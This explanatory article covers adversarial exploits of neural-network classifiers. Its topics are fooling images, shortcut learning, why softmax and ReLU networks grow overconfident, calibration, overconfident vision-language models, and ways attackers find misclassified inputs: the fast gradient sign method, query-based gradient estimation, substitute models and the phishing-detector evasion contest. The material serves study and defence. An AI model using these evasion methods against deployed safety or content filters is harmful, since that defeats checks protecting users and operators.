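# Costly exploits of neural-network classifiers in deployed systems

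## What does it mean to exploit what a network has learned?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Most classifiers that handle pictures, faces or voices are now neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Engineers train a network by running it on a large collection of examples labelled with the right answers, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Companies and governments use these classifiers to unlock phones, compare travellers with their passports, block harmful files and find road signs in front of a car.

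An exploit of a classifier is an input or procedure that uses what the network has learned to reliably get a result the operator did not intend. For example, a burglar who gets a face recognition lock to open by wearing a particular pair of glasses is exploiting the classifier, but one who forces the same door with a crowbar is not.

### From a picture to an open door

A hypothetical door lock illustrates the basic terms. A tenant has a camera on her front door, connected to a network that an installer trained on photographs of her and of other people. When someone stands outside, the camera takes a picture of 200 by 200 grey pixels, which the network receives as a list of 40,000 brightness values between 0 and 255. Through a long series of multiplications and additions, the network turns this list into one number between 0 and 1, the confidence score for the class "tenant". The installer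 has set a threshold of 0.90, and the software unlocks the door whenever the score is at least that high, without checking anything else.

Real phones work much like this, but they add a comparison step. In *A Tale of Two Errors*, a piece for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara explains that a phone stores a "template", a mathematical representation of its owner, during setup. At each later attempt, the phone makes a new template, scores its similarity to the stored one, and unlocks if the score is above the threshold.

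Every picture the camera could deliver is a point in a space with 40,000 dimensions, one for each pixel. There are 256 to the power of 40,000 such points, a number with more than 96,000 digits, and the network scores each one, including pictures that no camera will ever take. The points that score 0.90 or more form the region where the door opens. The surface separating this region from the rest is called the decision boundary. If the installer raises the threshold to 0.97, the surface moves and the region shrinks.

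The lock can err in two directions. If it opens for a stranger, that is a false accept; if it stays shut for the tenant, a false reject. (Biometrics specialists write "false match" and "false non-match" for the comparison itself.) The words go by the consequence, so a mail filter that lets a virus through has also produced a false accept. For a score $s$ and a threshold $t$, the two rates are

$$\text{false accept rate} = P(s \ge t \mid \text{stranger}), \qquad \text{false reject rate} = P(s < t \mid \text{tenant}).$$

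A higher threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. To measure both rates, NIST runs a maker's software on millions of comparisons, separates the scores for the same person from those for different people, and counts how many fall on the wrong side of each candidate threshold. Fiumara gives one false accept in 10,000 and one false reject in 100,000 as an example of a good setting for a phone. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for services that verify people's identities, set the same limit of 1 in 10,000 for false matches but allow 1 in 100 for false non-matches. If the tenant's lock only just met the guidelines and she came home 1,000 times a year, it would shut her out about ten times.

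A confidence score need not equal the chance that the answer is right. Suppose that the installer mounts the camera so that it scans everybody who walks past, 10,000 strangers for each time the tenant comes home. At the guidelines' two rates, for each of her returns the lock would open on average about once for a stranger and 0.99 times for her. The network would score each face as before, but because it now scans so many strangers, roughly half of all openings would be for the wrong person, each with a score of 0.90 or more.

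A second limitation, which matters more here, is that these error rates assume people are representing themselves, as Fiumara points out. The one-in-10,000 figure is for a random stranger who stands in front of the camera and does nothing special. It is of little use for estimating the error rate when a stranger has chosen what to show the camera.

### The rule that training finds

Usually many rules would give the right answers on the training examples, and the one the network learns may differ from the one the operator intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules classify these pictures correctly: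 go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the experimenters moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing. It had learned to go by position, and nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

Position here is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the operator meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues collect cases from larger networks and real images. Networks that recognise cows on pasture fail to recognise a cow on a beach, because the cows in the training photographs mostly stood on grass. A network can also describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new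 ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of the disease.

The tenant's lock could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the installer photographed her in the hallway in the evening, under an orange lamp, and took the pictures of other people from a collection shot in daylight. Orange light then separates the two classes very well. If he tests the lock on photographs he held back from the same two sources, it will pass, and neither the scores nor the error rates will show that it relies partly on the orange light. A stranger with an orange torch may have a far better than 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it.

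Most classifiers of this kind learn only a decision boundary, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Jason Yosinski, then a graduate student at Cornell, told Steele (2015), in *Images that fool computer vision raise security concerns*, that the networks had encoded only what it takes to tell fire trucks from the other classes, not what it takes to produce an image of one. Yellow and black stripes might therefore be enough for a network to classify an image as a school bus.

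The exploitable part is the difference between the learned rule and the intended rule. The door opens only for the tenant as long as the two rules agree, but where they disagree, some pictures wrongly open it and some pictures of the tenant fail to. Some of these differences are harder to name than "orange light". Geirhos and colleagues also mention that networks rely on fine patterns almost invisible to the human eye. They consider adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a network misclassify them, "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning.

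### Four ways to a wrong answer

People speak of "fooling the AI" for at least four different events, and the tenant's door can host all of them.

An attacker can compute the input by having a program search for a pattern that scores above 0.90. The program can run the search on the lock's network, on a similar network, or by testing many pictures on the lock itself. The attacker then prints the pattern on a card and holds it up to the camera. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion. In its purest form, the attacker makes the network assign a class he chose, using a change so small that a human still puts the picture in its original class.

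An ordinary user can improvise instead. A teenager from the next floor tries a wig, then a photograph of the tenant on his phone, then the orange torch, and keeps whatever works. A child who draws on a moustache, hoping that an age check has learned to treat facial hair as a sign of age, is doing the same. Neither has calculated anything, but their success depends on the learned rule as much as the printed card's does. Improvised and calculated attacks both exploit the decision boundary in the strict sense, because the input reaches the classifier normally, through the camera, and falls on the wrong side of the boundary. Vassilev and colleagues likewise classify masks and wigs as evasion, alongside the computed patterns.

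The evidence so far suggests that attackers mostly improvise. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of inputs that had troubled a commercial detector of phishing pages, which found that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. Giovanni Apruzzese and co-workers from industry and universities sum up the general view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient is the calculation of how to change each part of an input to move the classifier's score. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify anyone who computes gradients for real-world attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites the group for the lack of concrete evidence in network intrusion detection. It gives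 as reasons that a real attacker cannot read the numbers inside a deployed model and that outsiders cannot easily send such a system test queries.

Those reasons are good ones for intrusion detection, but weaker for a lock or a phone app that the attacker can test at leisure. A computed input that worked would also leave little evidence, since the log would show a high score and an open door. It is fair to say that nobody has found a case, but one could have gone unnoticed.

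Someone who can reach the wire between the camera and the network can disconnect the camera and feed in last week's video of the tenant, with no need for a pattern or a wig. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* describe this kind of attack, called an injection attack, as the insertion of forged or modified media between the point of capture and the component that does the comparison. They warn that a biometric comparison does not prevent it. The network may be working perfectly when it scores the picture as one of the tenant, but the system wrongly assumes that the picture shows who is at the door.

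Injecting a video file is not always clearly distinct from exploiting what the network has learned. A photograph held up to the lens also shows the tenant's real face. NIST's *Glossary* calls this a presentation attack, one aimed at the part of the system that captures the image. The camera records a sheet of paper or a screen, with edges and glare, and a network that had learned what the operator meant could have given the image a low score. An injected file need not contain any such trace. Some attacks combine the two methods. If the lock has a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, the injected video has to pass that as well, and if the check is itself a classifier, the attacker must again exploit a learned boundary. Vassilev and colleagues do not separate the two methods, and list deepfakes (forged video made with AI) alongside masks and wigs.

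Sometimes a classifier makes an error that nobody wanted. Fiumara came off a transatlantic flight to find that the kiosks of Global Entry, a US programme for travellers who have already passed a background check, had switched from fingerprints to faces. He tried several kiosks that failed to match him to his passport picture before one in the corner succeeded, because it was better shielded from the light reflecting off his shaved head. The failed matches were false rejects, but no attacker caused them, and Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy for that reason.

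Anyone who relies on the score also has to account for injection and honest error. Neither is strictly an exploit of the decision boundary, but both can produce the same score as one. A 0.97 in the lock's log may come from the tenant, the torch, last week's video or a cousin who looks like the tenant. The remedies differ, since retraining the network does not fix a tampered wire and the torch still works if the wire is sealed. An honest error can also turn into an exploit. Suppose a neighbour's orange bicycle lamp opens the door by accident one evening. If he notices and comes back with the lamp the next evening, the picture and the score may be exactly the same, but he now gets the result on purpose and can repeat it.

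### The warning of 2014

The phrase "costly exploits" comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). They made fooling images, pictures that mean nothing to people but that networks assigned to familiar classes with up to 99.99% confidence. They wrote that such false positives could be exploited wherever people deploy these networks to recognise images or other kinds of data.

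Nguyen and colleagues' first example was a security camera that relies on face or voice recognition. An attacker might present white noise in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice. They thought this could be "especially pernicious", since people nearby might not recognise that anyone was trying to compromise the system. Bystanders may be more likely to notice someone wearing a rubber mask of another person's face than someone holding a card of grey static. Their second example was a web page with background patterns that visitors do not notice but that lead an image-based search engine to file the page under a different topic. They also observed that more and more industries were using deep networks, including safety-critical ones such as driverless cars, and that this "raises the possibility of costly exploits via techniques that generate fooling images", but they did not describe a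 particular attack on a car.

A few months later Yosinski repeated the warning to Steele with slightly different examples. A face recognition system could accept an apparently abstract image as an authorised visitor, and malicious web pages could use images that slip past "safe search" filters. Fred Schneider, a computer security specialist at Cornell, also raised the possibility that intelligence agencies might use such networks to decide whether an activity is suspicious.

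The 2014 warning was worded cautiously ("one can imagine", "could", "possibility"). Nguyen and colleagues gave no date, probability or sum of money, and they had fed their images directly into the networks, without a camera or lock. Taken literally, the warning covers only inputs that somebody has computed, which excludes a wig or a tampered wire. But the reasoning behind it applies to those too. If networks give confident false positives, and people use the score to open doors or brake cars, then somebody has a motive to look for those false positives by whatever means are easiest.

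## Why are networks confident about inputs they have never seen?

Nguyen and colleagues used a program to search for images that a trained network would score highly, one for each class. The search mostly produced static and abstract patterns, although they had hoped for recognisable pictures, such as an image that scored highly for "starfish" and looked like a starfish.

They ran the search on two well-known networks, LeNet and AlexNet. LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, was trained on 60,000 examples from the MNIST collection and misclassified 0.94% of the digits in a separate test. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to remote controls, was trained on 1.3 million photographs from the ImageNet collection and misclassified 42.6% of test photographs.

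### Breeding pictures for a high score

The search program imitated evolution. For each class, it stored the highest-scoring image found so far. At each step it copied a stored image, altered the copy at random and ran it through the network. The copy replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher. The program needed the network's scores but not its internal values.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, an image was a list of pixel values that began as random noise and mutated independently, so the results looked like television static. In the indirect encoding, an image was a small formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Such a formula can contain a sine wave or a bell curve, and one mutation can change the whole picture, so the images tend to have stripes, symmetry and repetition. This encoding can produce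 recognisable pictures, since people had already used it to breed them on a website called Picbreeder.

With either encoding, LeNet's median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, on images that no person would read as digits. AlexNet was harder to fool with the static that the direct encoding produced. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. The indirect encoding produced abstract patterns, which reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations. That is about the same as AlexNet's median confidence on real test photographs that it classified correctly, which was 86.7%. Its median on all the test photographs was 60.3%.

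A third method, gradient ascent, repeatedly uses the gradient to adjust all the pixels to raise the score. It started from the average of the ImageNet photographs plus a little noise, and it also produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence.

Some of the images also fooled networks they were not evolved on. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design from different random starting values, then evolved patterned images on one network in each pair. For ImageNet, the other network gave the same label to 64.4% of the images on average, but both networks had confidence of 99% or more on only 6.1%. For digits, the figures were 46.0% and 27.3%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, 20.7% of the images kept their label in one direction and 17.3% in the other, compared with the 0.1% expected from random guessing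 among 1,000 classes. The search evidently finds some features that networks share and some that are specific to one network.

Several networks combined can also give high confidence scores to unfamiliar images. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of three networks with different designs and evolved images to raise that average. After 4,000 generations, the images for 231 of the 1,000 classes had at least 90% confidence, and the median confidence was 65.2%.

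### Teaching the network to reject them

LeNet could be fooled by images unlike anything in its training data, and adding such images to the data did not fix this. Nguyen and colleagues gave the network an eleventh class, "fooling image", filled it with 6,000 examples, retrained the network and evolved new images to fool it. They then added 1,000 of the new images and repeated the process until they had trained 15 networks, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. Median confidence in the newly evolved images dipped to 72.52% for the fourth network but was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

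On ImageNet, a single round of retraining worked far better, cutting median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. They had also put 9,000 images into the new class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and they report that retraining did not prevent fooling without this imbalance. The retrained network also classified 45 of 70 Picbreeder pictures as "fooling image", although people had bred those pictures to be recognisable. It had apparently learned the style of the image generator, so the 11.7% may be a poor measure of resistance to images made in other ways.

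Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated the experiments on AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50, like AlexNet, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. They also tried a simpler search, which starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes and the number of images the search could test per class.

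| Network | Direct encoding, 8,000 tests | Direct encoding, 50,000 tests | Indirect encoding, 2,000 tests | Pixel by pixel, 50,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 90.81% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 51.62% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 79.48% | 99.61% |

AlexNet seemed to resist static in 2014 mostly because the search was too short. Its median confidence rose from 26% to nearly 100% when the search could run about six times as long. The newest of the three networks was the easiest to fool with static. In the pixel-by-pixel images, between 96% and 99% of the pixels remained black.

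Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful protection, but they retrained only the last layer of each network, which is a weaker test than the one Nguyen and colleagues ran in 2014 by training a whole new network. For AlexNet and the indirect encoding, Gupta and colleagues lowered the median confidence from 90.81% to 83.97%, while Nguyen and colleagues got it down to 11.7%. ResNet-50 did become nearly immune to directly encoded static (2.60%), but the pixel-by-pixel search still reached 99.72% on it when given three times as many tests.

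### Every picture gets a class

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that this confidence arises because the networks are discriminative models, which estimate $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of class $y$ given input $x$. Training adjusts this estimate where there are examples, but the finished network divides all possible inputs among its classes, and the training photographs for the tenant's lock cover a tiny fraction of the pictures it could receive. The region for "tenant" can be far larger than the part of it that contains pictures of her. A picture deep inside the region, far from the decision boundary, may get a very high score even if it is also far from any photograph of a person.

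The missing quantity is $p(x)$, the probability that an input like this turns up at all. A generative model estimates the joint probability

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x),$$

and so contains both. If somebody held a card of static up to such a lock, $p(\text{tenant} \mid x)$ might still be 0.97, but $p(x)$ would be tiny and the software could discount the score. Nguyen and colleagues could not test this, because the generative models of the time did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's. Later work made the idea look less promising. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, cite two reports of generative models that gave high probability to inputs unlike their training data. A network has to learn $p(x)$ from examples too, and it can get that wrong in the same empty regions.

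### How a small lead becomes near-certainty

The last step of most classifiers makes the problem worse. Before that step, the network has one number per class, called a logit, which can be any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the $K$ logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ into confidence scores that add up to 1:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}.$$

Suppose the lock's network gives a picture a logit of 0.8 for "tenant" and 0.2 for "someone else". The confidence for "tenant" is $e^{0.8}/(e^{0.8}+e^{0.2})$, or about 0.65, and the door stays shut. If both logits are ten times as large, 8 and 2, the confidence is 0.998 and the door opens. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which has grown from 0.6 to 6. Logits of $-8$ and $-14$ would also give 0.998, so a picture that matches neither class well can still produce near-certainty if it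 matches one less badly than the other.

The role of the lead may also explain why, in the 2014 results, AlexNet was hardest to fool on cats and dogs, which have many classes in ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that, to fool the network, an image has to score high for one breed of spaniel without also scoring high for another. The other is that the network had seen so many cats and dogs that it had learned them better.

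Hein and colleagues proved that for a large family of networks the lead grows without limit as the input moves away from the data. The family consists of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and output zero for a negative one. For any given picture, some of the units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern of on and off stays the same, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant for each class:

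$$f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k.$$

There are only finitely many such patterns, and each holds in a convex region with flat sides. Now multiply every pixel by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight line, and a straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back to it. Since the regions are finite in number, the line must at some point enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is

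$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ leads every other class by a margin that grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its confidence tends to 1. The proof only requires that no two classes have exactly the same weights in that last region, and such a match would be very unusual in a trained network. An operator cannot fix the problem by dividing all the logits by a constant, because an input further out then gets the same confidence.

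Radial basis function networks, which Hein and colleagues also analysed, behave differently. They score an input by its distance from stored examples. Far from all the examples, every class gets nearly the same score, and with two classes the confidence would settle near 0.5. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the ReLU network but adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from the data.

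Hein and colleagues measured how much they had to multiply images of random noise before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network that reads MNIST digits, 8.1 for one that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and 28.1 for one that reads house numbers. As they acknowledge, the theorem needs an unbounded input space, but pixels have a maximum brightness, so most of the scaled images are invalid. They repeated the test after clipping the values to the permitted range, and between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still scored above 95% confidence. This result is useful, but it does not follow from the theorem, which only covers what happens as $\alpha$ grows without bound.

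Normalisation is a second limit on the theorem. The proof still holds if the software subtracts a fixed average from every pixel and divides by a fixed number, because this is just one more linear step. It fails if the software divides each picture by that picture's own contrast, because this cancels $\alpha$. Transformers such as ViT-B/16 do something similar internally, repeatedly rescaling the values passing through the network by their own spread, so the logits stop growing however large the input becomes. The theorem therefore does not explain why ViT-B/16 was the easiest of Gupta and colleagues' networks to fool, with images whose pixels were all within the permitted range. Nguyen and colleagues' account still applies, since a transformer also assigns a class to every picture.

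### Which pictures score high

Empty regions must belong to some class, but that does not explain which pictures end up deep inside the region for "guitar". Geirhos and colleagues partly explain this with their theory of shortcuts, which are unintended cues that ordinary testing does not expose.

A discriminative network can identify guitars by any feature that separates them from the other 999 classes, and once it has learned a simple one, the usual training objective does little to make it learn more. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. They also discuss one of the 2014 fooling images, an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, perhaps because of its curves or string-like lines. On this account, the network generalises to new inputs in a way nobody intended.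 They add that the set of images with a confident "guitar" label is enormous, and that many of them look to people like noise, aeroplanes, cats or food.

The patterned images of 2014 fit this theory well. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of the animal, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies, the confidence often dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising it. A network that relied on the overall structure of a remote control should have given a lower score to one with far too many buttons.

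The shortcut theory explains static and nearly black images less well, because nobody can say what the cue in them is. Geirhos and colleagues allow for patterns that people can barely see, and they may be right. But if every image with a high score must by definition contain a shortcut, no evidence could disprove the theory, and it does not help predict which image will get a high score next.

Texture, the obvious explanation for a network's confidence, seems to be ruled out for the images in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026). Borji started from small photographs that a network classified correctly and altered them heavily, using gradients to keep the network's answer the same. In a pilot, five people recognised 85% of the originals but only 8% of the most altered versions. The network still gave every one of those versions its original class with a confidence of about 1.0.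 By a standard measure, the altered images shared no texture with the originals, although some edges survived. A vision transformer, which relies more on shape, did worse on the altered images than a second convolutional network, which suggests that the edges did not carry the answer either. Whatever cue was left seems to have been largely specific to the network that Borji attacked.

### Right on average

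One might object that the scores are just badly adjusted and that an engineer could fix them. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that out of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted $n$ test answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, and took the average gap between the share of correct answers in a bin and its mean confidence, weighted by the size of the bin:

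$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, LeNet's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4.85 percentage points. A 110-layer network was more accurate but overconfident, with an average gap of 16.53 points. Guo and colleagues trace this to the way networks train. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident about them. Dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number, the "temperature", reduced the larger network's gap to 1.26 points without changing which class it predicted.

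The 2017 finding is now partly out of date. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image classifiers, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Yet ViT-B/16, which has no convolutions, was the network that Gupta and colleagues fooled most easily. The two results are compatible because calibration is an average over ordinary inputs, which do not include fooling images.

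The tenant's lock shows why the average is of so little help. Suppose its network gave a score of 0.99 to each of 10,000 test pictures and was right about 9,900 of them, which makes it perfectly calibrated on that test. Adding a card of static that also scores 0.99 lowers the share of correct answers only from 99% to 98.99%, but whoever owns the card can open the door every time. The 99% holds for pictures that turn up in the way the test pictures did, but an attacker can choose one of the 100 that the network got wrong, or a kind of picture that was never in the test. Guo and colleagues also define a stricter measure for high-risk uses, which reports the worst bin instead of the average over all bins, but it does not help here because it still averages over the pictures within each bin.

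On Borji's altered images, the calibration error was about zero, and two detectors that rely on the network's outputs flagged none of the images. Borji counted the original class as the correct answer, so a network that still predicted that class with full confidence would have no calibration error. If he had counted "unrecognisable" as correct, the error would have been close to its maximum. Still, an operator who saw only the scores could not have told these images from clear photographs.

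### Models that look and talk

Many newer systems use vision-language models, which accept images along with text. One of the earliest, CLIP, scores how well a caption fits an image. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes fooling images that each score highly for many captions, such as the titles of famous artworks. Blurring any part of such an image lowered its score noticeably, so printing and photographing it would probably lower the score too.

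Models that answer questions in words can be extremely overconfident even when nobody tries to fool them. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion adjustable numbers, on 2,000 questions about photographs. Its confidence, measured as the probability it gave to the words of its answer, was at least 0.9 on every question and averaged 0.999, but it got only 55.6% right. A confidence threshold is useless for filtering out wrong answers when nearly all scores are this high. *Edge Reliability Gap* warns that the scores may be partly an artefact, because the probability of a short answer can approach 1 for reasons unrelated to its reliability. SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model, had more widely spread scores and was only moderately overconfident.

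Another approach has the model state its confidence as part of its answer. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains models to do this better. Its manual review of 1,000 samples found that confident wrong answers came mostly from the model describing things that were not in the picture, although "confident" meant anything above 0.40. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) then examined models with this training. Their calibration error was lower, but their stated confidence was no more dependent on whether the reasoning behind the answer was sound, and in some tests it was less so. This dependence was weakest for the part of the reasoning that describes the picture. A model could lower its calibration error by learning how often it is right about questions of a certain type, without its confidence reflecting how well it has read the image.

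An average can also hide large differences between ordinary cases. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model of similar size, on 13,077 yes-or-no questions about dialogues between two people. When the model was given only one speaker's map, its mean confidence was 0.929 and its calibration error was 0.185. The error was 0.061 on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 0.524 on those whose correct answer was "no". Someone could therefore get a confident wrong "yes" from this model by picking questions whose correct answer is "no", without computing anything.

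## How do people find inputs that a network gets wrong?

The search programs of 2014 accepted any picture that scored high enough. Most attackers have less freedom because they start with something they need to keep, such as a face, a piece of malware or a web page that imitates a bank. They must find a change that alters the network's output but leaves the input usable. They can calculate this change from the network's internal numbers, infer it from the outputs, or try different changes until one works.

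### Calculating with the network in hand

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple argument for why a tiny change can be enough. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the classifier receives colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 150,528 numbers, which the software scales to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker limits himself to changing each number by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, so nobody will see the difference. He raises every number that has a positive weight and lowers every number that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the score in the same direction. For $n$ inputs, a mean absolute weight $m$ and a maximum change $\epsilon$, the score rises by $\epsilon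 m n$. If the mean absolute weight is 0.01, this is

$$\frac{1}{255} \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 5.9.$$

Suppose this classifier controlled the tenant's door, and that for a stranger's picture the class "tenant" trailed "someone else" by 3. The confidence for "tenant" would be about 0.05 before the change and 0.95 after it, so the door would open. (The real shift would be slightly smaller, because a pixel that is already fully black or white can move in only one direction.)

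The shift is large because there are so many inputs. With the same weights but only the 40,000 grey pixels of the original lock, it would be about 1.6. Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing, even with 150,528 inputs. If every weight had a size of 0.01, the noise's positive and negative effects would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.015.

A neural network does not have one fixed weight per pixel, but near any given picture the gradient plays the same role. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method adds to the input the change

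$$\eta = \epsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\bigr).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the network's adjustable numbers and $J$ the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how each input number affects that error, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each effect. One such step made a network that reads MNIST digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with a mean confidence of 97.6%. The step was a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see, but people could still read the digits. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, changing each pixel by about one brightness level changed how GoogLeNet classified a photograph.

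The linear argument only partly explains why this works on deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered version lie in different linear regions, contrary to the argument's assumption, and that networks are less linear in the direction of the gradient sign than in a random direction. The worked example therefore shows how tiny changes add up, but it does not predict how far a deep network's score will move. Attackers can deal with the nonlinearity by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one.

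To use this method, an attacker needs the network's internal numbers, which are sometimes easy to get. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of phone apps by Sun and co-workers, who found that 41% of the apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. An attacker can also install a security product on his own computer and study it there, as researchers did with Cylance's malware filter in 2019.

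The attacker also has to deliver the altered numbers to the network, which is hard if a camera takes the picture. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, and concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) that most relevant attackers cannot make such small changes to a model's input. An object can carry a coarser pattern, as with the printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition in a laboratory. However, when Evtimov, Cui and colleagues tested such objects on video, the network's answer was close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others.

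### Working from the answers

An attacker without access to a network's internals can estimate its gradient from its outputs. If brightening a pixel raises the score, the gradient at that pixel is positive. Checking the pixels one at a time would take about 40,000 queries per step against the tenant's lock, so practical methods vary many pixels at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image recognition service, that required no knowledge of its design or training data. The evolutionary searches for fooling images used up to 50,000 queries per class.

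An attacker can also use the queries to build a copy of the target. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced a method in which the attacker makes up a set of inputs, has the target label them and trains a substitute network on the results. The attacker then computes adversarial examples on the substitute, whose weights are known. The target also misclassifies many of these examples, apparently because the two models have correlated gradients. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them.

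*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes training substitute models to imitate two hosted classifiers, with 800 queries to each, and then crafting inputs to fool the substitutes. The model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of these inputs, although it was not a neural network, and the one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. However, the researchers had created the hosted models in their own accounts, so they did not have to get past the other checks that surround a classifier in a working product.

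If a public network is similar enough to the target, the attacker can use it as the substitute and needs no queries, but this is less reliable. Only about one in five of the 2014 fooling images got the same label from AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

A 2021 contest showed that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Contestants were given ten phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. They had to change each page's code, without changing how the page looked in a browser, so that each of seven detectors gave it a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, and the team with the fewest queries won.

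Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the contest's records and compared these counts with the time each team took. The contestant with 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, waited to see how few queries their rivals needed, made their first submission on day 31 and finished on day 42. They needed few queries because they knew web pages very well and made careful changes by hand. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated its search and may have put in the least human effort. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) later automated attacks on phishing detectors with an optimiser designed to need few queries.

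### Trying things and passing them on

People can find inputs that a network gets wrong by improvising, without knowing any machine learning. Children, for example, have held video-game faces up to age checks. People need only an idea, a system that lets them try again, and some sign of whether the idea worked. The idea often comes from knowing the field. A phisher who knows that filters read the text in images may blur the company's name, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have used tricks against text recognition for decades.

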